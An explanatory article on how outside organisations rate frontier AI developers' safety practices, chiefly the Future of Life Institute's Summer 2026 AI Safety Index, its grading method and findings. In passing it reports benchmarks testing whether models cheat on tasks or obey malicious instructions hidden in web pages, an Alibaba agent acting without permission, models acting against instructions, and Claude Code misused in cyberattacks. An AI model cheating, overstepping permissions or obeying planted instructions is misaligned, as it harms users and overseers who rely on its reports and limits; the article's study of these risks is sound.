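# Ratings of frontier AI developers' safety practices in the United States, Europe and China

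## What safety ratings of AI developers measure, and who issues them

A safety rating of an AI developer is an outside assessment of how well the company handles the dangers of the AI models it builds. Three organisations produce the main ones. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best known, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the index, now in its fourth edition, a panel of experts gives companies letter grades. SaferAI, a French non-profit specialising in risk management, scores the safety documents that companies publish. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, writes reports on the state of AI safety in China. The three organisations examine different things, so their results are not directly comparable.

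### Frontier developers

All three write about frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. A group of companies that signed safety promises at a 2024 summit in Seoul defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents). Under that definition, a company can stop being a frontier developer if its models don't improve while other companies' models do.

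The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", the law's term for risks specific to the most advanced models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single arithmetic steps). The experts who drafted a code of practice for such models assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In the statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models may exceed the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years.

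The AI Safety Index selected companies in a third way. It used Arena's ranking of models, which is based on users' votes between competing answers, as it stood on 11 April 2026. It also considered which companies were still investing in frontier models, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The nine selected were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and Mistral from France. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on the selection date (it released V4 afterwards), but the Future of Life Institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment. The regional rule guarantees a European company a place wherever it ranks. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which all publish safety documents of the kind that SaferAI scores, are absent.

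### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a document in which a company states which severe risks it tests for, the level of risk at which it acts, and what it then does. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September.

The central device is the threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the framework requires a response. For example, an invented company called Northlight worries that criminals could use its next model to break into computer networks. It commits to testing, before release, how many of ten simulated company networks the model can break into without human help. Such a test of whether a model could help cause severe harm is called a dangerous-capability evaluation. If the model breaks into three or more, it has reached the threshold, and Northlight will release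 it only once a filter blocks at least 95 per cent of attack requests in a test that an outside firm runs. Northlight will also keep the model's parameters on servers that only a few named employees can reach, since a thief who copied the parameters could run the model without the filter.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for release and some form of internal or external oversight. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. The dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. The frameworks of Cohere and Nvidia also cover more everyday harms such as unlawful discrimination.

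OpenAI's framework, in the version METR compared, has two levels. A model reaches "High" for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, which means help beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it releases the model. At "Critical", where a model could for instance help an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen, safeguards must be in place during development. OpenAI has to decide how much help counts as meaningful. Microsoft defends wording of this kind, arguing that the science of measuring such risks is young and companies need flexibility, while xAI and Magic, a smaller American developer, rely more on numerical test results. The Seoul signatories accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but a threshold defined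 in words makes that hard for anyone outside the company. An outsider who saw the test results could check a company's decision under Northlight's rule, but could still disagree in good faith with a decision that depended on a word like "meaningful".

Companies also revise their frameworks often, so a rating applies only to the version that was rated. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later.

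### The Seoul commitments

Safety frameworks spread after the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary public promises that no law enforces. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now Z.ai. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how it would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The one exception was that companies could withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets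 to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

Four more companies joined later; the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions on 7 February 2025. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework by December 2025, as promised. Of the other six, IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices, and Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates had published none. Two later signatories, the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax, had not published one either. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai, nor from Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments. Chinese companies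 do have domestic rules and pledges.

It is hard to say how much of this the Seoul summit caused. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks in 2023, months before it. The summit does seem to have had some effect, because the number of frameworks grew from three in August 2024, when METR first compared them, to twelve sixteen months later, and most of the new developers had signed a commitment at Seoul that included a deadline. By 2026, though, laws in the United States and Europe were pushing developers in the same direction, and the Index's staff connect that year's fuller frameworks with approaching legal deadlines.

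### The European Code of Practice

The European rules have more legal force. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents the Code, published on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary tool that companies can sign and follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that do not sign have the same duties and must show by other means that they meet them. Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

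Signatories to that third chapter promise to write a more extensive safety framework than the Seoul commitments called for. They define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached. They describe the safeguards each tier would trigger, estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and name who in the company is responsible for each risk. Before release, they assess the model in full and write a report on it. They also give outside evaluators free access to their models and report serious incidents, within two days if critical infrastructure is harmed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models and order recalls took effect on 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August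 2027 to comply.

Raters can use only part of this information, because developers send the complete, unredacted framework to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI regulation, within five business days. The public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them helps to reduce risk.

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code at the start of August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's list had 21 names plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Most of the 21 are small or specialised providers. Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, while Meta, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list. Mistral has not published a safety framework, although the Code's safety chapter centres on one. This is not necessarily a breach, since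 the chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and the framework goes to the regulator first. But raters who rely on public documents have no Mistral framework to assess.

### Documents, conduct and model behaviour

A rater can examine what a company writes, what it does, or how its models behave. In the invented case, anyone can read Northlight's framework online and confirm that it contains a threshold of three networks. Northlight's conduct includes whether it ran the test before release and whether it held the model back when the filter failed. A tester can check the behaviour of the model on sale today by asking it for help breaking into a network. The results can differ, since Northlight might have an excellent framework that its managers ignore, or a poor framework and a cautious model.

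SaferAI rates companies' published frameworks. The AI Safety Index rates documents, practices and model behavior, giving each company one grade in each of six domains, which are groups of indicators. One domain covers frameworks. The risk assessment domain covers tests the company has carried out and excludes stated intentions. The current harms domain includes the company's record of incidents and its results on public safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Concordia AI's reports cover the documents and practices of Chinese developers alongside Chinese policy and research.

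Outsiders learn about companies' conduct mostly from documents the companies write, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify these and has to assume they are true. The raters also use each other's work. For its domain on frameworks, the Institute's Index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence that SaferAI supplied, though its own panel does the grading. If both raters find a framework weak, their findings are therefore only partly independent.

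Ratings of behaviour need no cooperation from a company beyond access to its model. The newest is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan, an American AI safety start-up, launched on 1 December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks, including tests of whether a model cheats to score well on a task and whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It is also developing safety benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it rates.

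| Assessment and issuer | Country of issuer | Object assessed | Companies covered | Form of result | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | United States | Documents, conduct and model behaviour | Nine: five American, three Chinese, one French | Letter grades and scores | Summer 2026 (July 2026) |
| Framework ratings, SaferAI | France | Documents | Developers with a published safety framework | Percentages | July 2026 update |
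| State of AI Safety in China, Concordia AI | China | Documents and conduct, with national policy and research | Chinese developers | Written report | Series since 2023 |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker, Gray Swan | United States | Model behaviour | Makers of leading closed and open-weight models | Failure rates per benchmark | Launched December 2026 |

Other projects assess some of the same practices. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measured how much developers disclose. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, last updated in September 2025, tracked how companies try to avert catastrophic risks.

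### Why outsiders do the rating

Few laws require developers to disclose enough for their safety practices to be compared. California's SB 53 goes furthest, requiring large frontier developers to write a safety framework, comply with it and publish it on their websites. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. But under SB 53 each company describes its approach to thresholds in its own terms, so the frameworks do not share a scale. Regulators in Brussels receive more information, but in confidence.

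At the time of the Seoul summit, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected the commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety" and to inform policy. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield said then that the public and government leaders could not see enough to assess the risks. Ratings are meant to give legislators and others some of that information. They also give reporters a ranking to write about. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) used the July edition of the Index to argue that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The web page of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, *The Economist* and Reuters among the outlets that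 covered earlier editions.

Buyers want more specific information, such as how a model behaves by default, as Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter put it when the tracker launched. This matters to a firm that plans to run an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) on its own servers. Most public data on default behavior comes from the developers' own tests, and a company grade measures it only indirectly. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), written for business technology buyers, warned that the Index's scores "are not certifications" of how safely a given model performs in use, because they combine governance and transparency with technical risk assessment.

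## How the AI Safety Index turns evidence into grades

For each edition of the AI Safety Index, staff at the Future of Life Institute choose the companies and indicators and collect the evidence. A panel of outside experts then reads the evidence and grades the companies.

### Companies, models and dates

The staff chose the nine companies using Arena's ranking, continued investment and the regional rule. They also checked Arena's older rankings to see how long each company had stayed near the top. The Institute doesn't specify how much investment is enough, so keeping DeepSeek was a matter of judgement. Arena's ranking is only a rough guide to which companies matter most for safety, because it measures whose answers users prefer, not whose models could do the most harm.

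Each company gets one set of grades, but much of the evidence concerns a single model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For some companies, the model differs between indicators. The staff assessed xAI's risk testing on Grok 4.1, its watermarking and privacy on Grok 4.2, and its benchmark results on Grok 4.3. A company that releases new versions quickly can therefore receive a grade based on tests of one model and the behaviour of another.

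The staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and sent it to the panel the same day. The report came out in July, and its introduction covers some events after 3 June, including a post that OpenAI published on 8 June. The Institute's list of OpenAI's achievements also includes a call for global institutions that could slow AI development. The call may come from the 8 June post, which was published too late to be part of the panel's evidence.

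### Indicators and evidence

Thirty-five of the 37 indicators come from the previous edition, which makes it easier to follow a company over time. The two new ones, on major safety incidents and military use, are in the Current Harms domain. The Institute chose indicators for which public evidence shows meaningful differences between companies. This leaves out some important practices. For example, no indicator covers spending on protecting a model's parameters from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

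The six domains count equally in the overall score, although they contain between four and ten indicators each. The last column of the table shows how much a single indicator would count if a reviewer weighted all the indicators in a domain equally.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Share of overall score per indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Dangerous-capability evaluations; external testing before release | 2.8% |
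| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks; watermarks; incidents; military use | 1.9% |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Risk identification; risk governance | 4.2% |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling advanced AI; technical safety research | 4.2% |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure; whistleblowing policy | 4.2% |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Signed commitments; stance on AI laws | 1.7% |

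With equal weights, the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy counts two and a half times as much as signing the European Code of Practice. Reviewers don't have to use equal weights, so the real shares are unknown.

Some actions count in more than one category. Signing the Seoul commitments is an indicator under Information Sharing, and Mistral, which has no safety framework, received some credit under Safety Frameworks for signing them. One reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic".

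Most of the evidence is public. The staff read system cards (reports that companies publish with new models, describing what a model can do and how it was tested), research papers, policies, interviews and testimony to governments. They preferred companies' own documents to second-hand accounts, but used investigative journalism to find practices that companies had not disclosed. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports employees who report risks, helped them assess whistleblowing policies. For technical safety research, they started from the list on the website AI Lab Watch, then added newer work and companies that the site had left out.

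On 20 April the staff also emailed the companies a survey about matters on which there is little public information. It covers whistleblowing, external testing, the use of models inside the company, and safety teams. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. This edition's survey is the first to include a question about the financial and other ties between a company and each of its external testers. OpenAI listed only the American and British government testing institutes and METR as testers without financial ties to the company.

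The staff arranged the evidence by company in grading sheets, which also define each indicator and explain why it matters. The sheets summarise the relevant Chinese rules, the European Code of Practice and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Institute told reviewers to treat these summaries as background, not as a marking scheme. It added the Chinese material because reviewers might otherwise judge Chinese companies by how many voluntary documents they publish, and publishing such documents is more common in the United States.

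### Two indicators up close

HELM Safety, a benchmark from Stanford University, is one of the index's most factual indicators. It combines five tests. HarmBench measures how well a model resists attempts to trick it into harmful answers, BBQ measures social bias, and XSTest measures whether the model can be harmless without becoming unhelpful. The other two are SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam, which imitates hostile users. BBQ answers must match the correct answer exactly. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both from companies in the index, judge the answers to the other four tests. Each test gives a score between 0 and 1, and the HELM Safety score is the average.

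The staff retrieved the results on 31 May. Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3.6-max-preview had the highest average (0.98), followed by GPT-5.5 (0.97) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.96). Mistral's model had the lowest (0.67), and there was no result for Meta's Muse Spark.

Even these averages involve a choice that the Institute does not explain. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is listed with 0.00 on BBQ and an average of 0.87, which is the average of its other four test scores. Leaving BBQ out may be right, since a model that guessed would get some answers correct, and a score of exactly zero looks like a failed test run. But the sheet still shows the zero and has no note about the average. With all five tests included, Gemini's average would be 0.70, only slightly ahead of Mistral's.

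Major Safety Incidents and Response, one of the new indicators, calls for much more judgement. The sheet lists publicly reported incidents in which a company's AI caused serious harm or could have done so, and describes the company's response. The incidents differ greatly:

- **OpenAI:** The entry includes lawsuits over the deaths of users. It also covers a mass shooting in Canada, months after OpenAI employees had reportedly recommended telling the police about the killer's conversations with ChatGPT.
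- **xAI:** Researchers found that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children.
- **DeepSeek:** The company left a database with more than a million records, including users' chats, open to anyone without a password.
- **Mistral:** Hackers stole the company's source code, so here it was the victim.

Anthropic has two entries. In September 2025 it discovered that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, in cyberattacks on about thirty organisations. It banned the accounts, told the affected organisations and published a report, which critics said gave too little technical detail. The second entry is a press report linking Claude to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed at least 175 people in February 2026. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied the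 link.

Reviewers have no severity scale for comparing these cases, so they have to decide how much an unconfirmed press report should count, and whether Anthropic deserves credit for exposing the espionage or blame because it was possible. A long list may mean that a company is careless, or that it has hundreds of millions of users and many journalists watching it. The Minab strike also appears under the other new indicator, Military Use of AI, so it can lower Anthropic's grade twice in the same domain.

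Each reviewer reads all nine indicator sheets in Current Harms and gives each company one letter grade covering them all. The Institute therefore has no rule for converting an average of 0.96 on HELM Safety, or a list of incidents, into part of that grade.

### The panel and the calculation

Seven experts graded the Summer 2026 edition:

- David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of the organisation Evitable
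- Sharon Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison
- Tegan Maharaj, who works on responsible AI at HEC Montréal
- Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley
- Robert Trager, a specialist in international governance at Oxford
- Yi Zeng, a professor at Renmin University and founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance

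The panelists are volunteers, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. Trager is the only new member since the previous edition. The Institute says it chose the panel for its expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

Not every reviewer graded every domain, because the Institute assigned them to the ones closest to their expertise. Their letters become numbers on the American grade scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3 and so on down to D- at 0.7 and F at 0. Two averages follow:

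*Domain score = sum of the reviewers' grades ÷ number of reviewers who graded the domain*

*Overall score = sum of the six domain scores ÷ 6*

Suppose three reviewers give Northlight, the invented company, a B, a C+ and a C for risk assessment. Its score in that domain is (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) ÷ 3 = 2.43, which the Institute would publish as a C+.

Anthropic's printed grades are C+ for Risk Assessment, B- for Current Harms, B- for Safety Frameworks, D+ for Existential Safety, B for Governance and Accountability, and B+ for Information Sharing. Converted back into numbers, they give:

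*(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55*

The Institute reports 2.66. The figures differ because the Institute uses the full domain scores, which the letter grades show only approximately. A domain score of 2.9, for instance, would appear as a B- and count as only 2.7 in this calculation.

The Index seems to round scores down to a letter grade. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is closest to a B- (2.7), but its grade is a C+. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below a C+ (2.3), but it received a C. All nine overall grades fit this rule. The domain grades seem to be rounded down too, because every company's reported overall score is higher than the average of its domain letters. Ordinary rounding cannot explain Meta's domain letters, which average 1.05. If each were the letter closest to the actual domain score, Meta's overall score could be at most about 1.26, but the Institute reports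 1.32.

Rounding down is reasonable, since a grade then means that a company has fully reached that level. But the Future of Life Institute doesn't mention this rule in its methodology, and the rule has a large effect on how the results look. If scores were rounded to the closest letter grade, six of the nine companies would move up one step, and one company would fail instead of three. The report also gives OpenAI two different grades for the same score, a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text introducing the results. The rounding rule implies that the C is correct. On the index's web page, the Institute describes a simpler scale with no plus or minus grades, on which 4.0 would be the maximum.

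Small differences in score mean little. Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade by one step, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.0125, enough to close that gap. Anthropic is 0.04 below a B-, and with four reviewers in each domain, raising about three of its 24 grades by one step would close that gap too. The 0.38 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is much less sensitive to such changes.

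An average also lets strength in one area offset weakness in another. Anthropic's B+ for Information Sharing offsets its D+ for Existential Safety, although publishing a great deal does not make up for having no credible plan to control a dangerous system. The choice of domains therefore affects the overall score. Without Existential Safety, Anthropic's score would be at least 2.80, a B-. The Institute included that domain because it considers planning for existential risks urgent and because the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it.

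### Expert discretion and absolute standards

The Institute sets no fixed weights within a domain because it wants experts to emphasise what they consider most critical. This is reasonable, because no one knows how much a bug bounty (a reward for outsiders who find flaws) should count compared with a biological weapons test, and a formula would only hide the guess. An expert can also notice when a company has a well-written policy but does not follow it. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, for example, but reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that forbade a former employee to criticise it.

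Two reviewers can reasonably reach different grades from the same evidence. For example, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release the parameters of their best models. This counts against them under one Current Harms indicator, because anyone can then remove the models' safeguards, but in their favour under another, on privacy, because users can run the models privately without sending data to the company. A reviewer who worries mainly about misuse could give these companies quite different grades from one who worries mainly about privacy.

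The Institute acknowledges an "inherent tension" between letting experts choose the weights and keeping the grades consistent. Its main remedy is a scale for each domain that describes what each letter means. In Risk Assessment, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with independent review and "no serious harm potential". A C means partial assessments with little external input, and an F means no credible assessment at all. Reviewers compare each company with these descriptions, not with the other companies, because the Institute believes expectations should be the same whatever a company's size or country. Every company can therefore get a low grade, whereas grading on a curve would give the best company an A however poor its practices were.

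The descriptions still leave a lot of room for judgment. Each one combines several requirements, and a company may meet some of them and miss others. None of the nine companies could get an A in Risk Assessment this time, because none of their entries mentions an independent review of the company's safety evaluations. The requirement of "no serious harm potential" is odd in a domain about testing, because a company could do excellent testing on a dangerous model. "State-of-the-art" depends on what the best companies do at the time, so the standard is partly relative.

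### Confidential grades

The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the reviewers agreed. An average of 2.0, a C, could come from three Cs or from an A, a C and an F. Three Cs would be a solid finding, but readers would learn little about the company from an average of such different grades. Researchers who use human judges normally report how often the judges agree, but the index doesn't include this figure.

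The reviewers' published comments suggest that they disagreed in places. Under Governance and Accountability, some found too little evidence to evaluate DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that there had been no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. Each reviewer seems to have decided alone how to treat missing evidence.

The Institute does not explain the secrecy in its methodology. The secrecy may be meant to protect academics who depend on the companies for funding, access or jobs for their students. If so, the Institute could still publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain, or the spread, without naming anyone. It could also state how many reviewers graded each domain, which is missing from the methodology.

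This last number matters when readers compare domains. If the strictest reviewers graded Existential Safety, that would explain some of its low grades. The Institute calls it the industry's weakest domain, and the reviewers' comments support that, but outsiders can't separate the effect of weak practices from that of strict reviewers. Comparisons between companies within a domain are more reliable, because each reviewer is asked to grade every company. Comparisons with earlier editions are less reliable, because a new member joined the panel and the reviewers may have changed their weights.

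### The panel's views

The panel as a whole may also be too strict. The Future of Life Institute, which aims to reduce large-scale risks, chose the members, and some of them hold strong public views. Krueger initiated a well-known statement on the risks of AI, and on the index's web page he calls the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". Revanur's organisation campaigns for AI regulation, and one of the index's indicators tracks how companies respond to proposed regulation. The Institute accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements and says it is trying to diversify the panel. One of the seven reviewers works in China, and none of their listed universities is in the European Union.

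Krueger and Russell have studied these risks for years, and their criticism may be what an informed reader would conclude from the evidence rather than a sign of bias. A strict panel would also lower every company's grade, so it would affect the level of the grades more than the order of the companies. The ranking therefore deserves more trust than a statement such as "no company scored above a C+". A different panel could well have given Anthropic a B, but it would be very unlikely to put Mistral ahead of Anthropic on this evidence.

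### Credit for answering the survey

Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators are open to a different objection. One is whether a company answered the Institute's own survey. Answering voluntary questions is a form of transparency, especially since the Institute publishes the answers in full. But a company that would rather give the same information to a regulator, or publish it itself, loses credit for not cooperating with the Institute.

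The other indicator is whether a company endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Endorsement is a policy position and doesn't show how carefully a company tests its models. The methodology's one-line definition doesn't name the statement's organisers, so a reader can't tell from it whether the Institute is giving companies credit for supporting its own campaign.

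With equal weights, moving from an F to an A on either indicator raises a company's overall score by about 0.07 points, or about 0.13 for both. That could move a company across a grade boundary, but it could not close the gap between the leading companies and the rest.

### Errors in the report

The report also contains several small errors. The Institute refers to "eight companies" but lists nine. It says that no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety, which is true, but the highest grade there is a D+. The survey has 35 questions according to the methodology, but the groups in the table of contents add up to 34, and the evidence on OpenAI cites an answer to question 44.

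The report contradicts its own grading sheets on a more serious matter, the timing of external testing. The Institute states that only OpenAI disclosed whether this testing took place before or after broad use of the model inside the company, and criticises OpenAI for finishing it afterwards. But Meta's entry in the grading sheets shows that Meta finished external testing before broad internal use. The reviewers had that sheet, so the mistake may be only in the write-up. The Gemini average, by contrast, was in the evidence itself and left out one of the five tests, which affected anyone who relied on it for Google DeepMind's Current Harms grade.

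## What the AI Safety Index found about American, Chinese and European companies

On 4 December 2026 the Summer 2026 edition was still the newest AI Safety Index. The previous winter edition had come out on 2 December 2025, so a new one may follow soon. In the summer edition Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral came last with an F. These are the grades that the Future of Life Institute published:

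| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance and Accountability | Information Sharing | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind (US) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 | C |
| Meta (US) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
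| Z.ai (China) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI (US) | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 | F |

The top three companies form a group of their own, because the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta (0.69) is larger than the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind (0.65). Meta is alone in the middle, and the other five score below 0.9. The difference between a D- and an F is small, at least for xAI, which missed a D- by 0.05. If four reviewers graded each domain, two of them could have lifted xAI's overall grade to a D- by each raising one F to a D-.

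### What the leading three have

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish evidence that they test their models for dangerous abilities, while most of the other companies publish little or none. The three companies run some of the tests on versions trained not to refuse, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. They also give the model software tools, let outside organisations test it, and pay people who find flaws.

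The evidence on biological weapons illustrates the difference. Anthropic asked nine biology experts and two chemistry experts to try to get help with known weapons from Claude Opus 4.7. They found it good at combining published research but weak where a task needed a new approach. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with twelve scientists on questions about 52 laboratory protocols, among other tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the American government's testing institute then ran their own evaluations. For DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3, the same row of the grading sheet reads only "Not Mentioned". Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in real software, but the Institute's staff did not count this as risk assessment.

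Meta did much of this work too. It concluded that without safeguards its Muse Spark model would meet Meta's own "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, then added safeguards that it says reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Reviewers noted that Meta had not tested for manipulation. That omission doesn't seem large enough to explain a grade three steps below Google DeepMind's, and the published comments give few other reasons.

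A C+ is a mediocre grade, and the reviewers had several complaints about the leaders. According to the Institute, no company tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which compares people who use a model with people who don't. The evidence on Google DeepMind includes early results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, but that entry draws partly on a report about an older model, Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers. One reviewer thought the companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and called their focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)".

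In Safety Frameworks, the main division is between the five American companies, which have each published a framework, and the other four, which have not. Reviewers thought Anthropic's framework was the most detailed. It names an officer responsible for the policy and provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. xAI's framework has some useful thresholds, but it does not specify who decides what happens when a model crosses one. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework, but each got a D- because reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams.

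Reviewers could not find a person or body with firm power to stop a release, even in the better frameworks. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without top management's agreement. Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment.

Only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published a whistleblowing policy. Both policies offer several ways to report a concern, some anonymous, but score at or near zero on their rules for investigating reports. The lowest grades in this domain are harder to interpret. Alibaba Cloud received a D- although reviewers cited retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault, while Z.ai received an F with no reported retaliation.

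The three leading companies all score highest in Information Sharing. Anthropic is the only company that publishes both its models' system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message) and a specification of how they should behave. OpenAI publishes a specification, and xAI publishes some prompts. Reviewers also considered political activity in this domain, so lobbying against regulation lowers a company's score. They credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement on AI laws and criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53 and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group. They saw a difference between the public messages of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Google's lobbying.

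### Why Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud beat Meta and xAI on current harms

Current Harms is the only domain in which any Chinese company scored higher than Meta. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C-, Meta a D- and xAI an F.

The published comments on this domain make the reasons for Alibaba Cloud's grade fairly clear, but they do not explain Z.ai's. Reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results "stronger than expected" and liked its openness about its models' tendency to act against instructions. They also credited the company with properly handling an incident in which one of its AI agents acted without permission.

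Meta and xAI lost marks for harm to people. One reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues", citing a $375 million jury verdict against the company, and reviewers also mentioned its sexual companion chatbots. The main criticism of xAI was the mass production of sexualised images, including images of children.

The grades depended on more than incidents. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both received a C even though they face lawsuits over the deaths of users, and OpenAI's strong benchmark results probably helped it. Reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, which came first in the domain, so military work does not explain the ranking. American officials have accused all three Chinese companies of supporting China's military, which Z.ai and Alibaba deny.

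The comparison between Meta and Alibaba Cloud should be treated with caution. Both had a D+ in this domain in the winter edition. The gap appeared in the edition that added indicators on incidents and military use, and a company's list of incidents depends partly on how many people are watching the company. The benchmark results are better evidence that Alibaba's models behave well.

### Why no company passed D+ on existential safety

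The Institute's staff and reviewers concluded that not even Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had an explicit, credible plan to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability. These three scored above the rest because they have published more research on the problem and given more support to outside researchers. Meta got an F, although reviewers noticed that it had begun to engage with the subject.

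Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI and humans risk permanently losing control. One reviewer judged Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The three Chinese companies largely defer to their government's guidance, which the Institute considers "complete passivity" about highly advanced systems.

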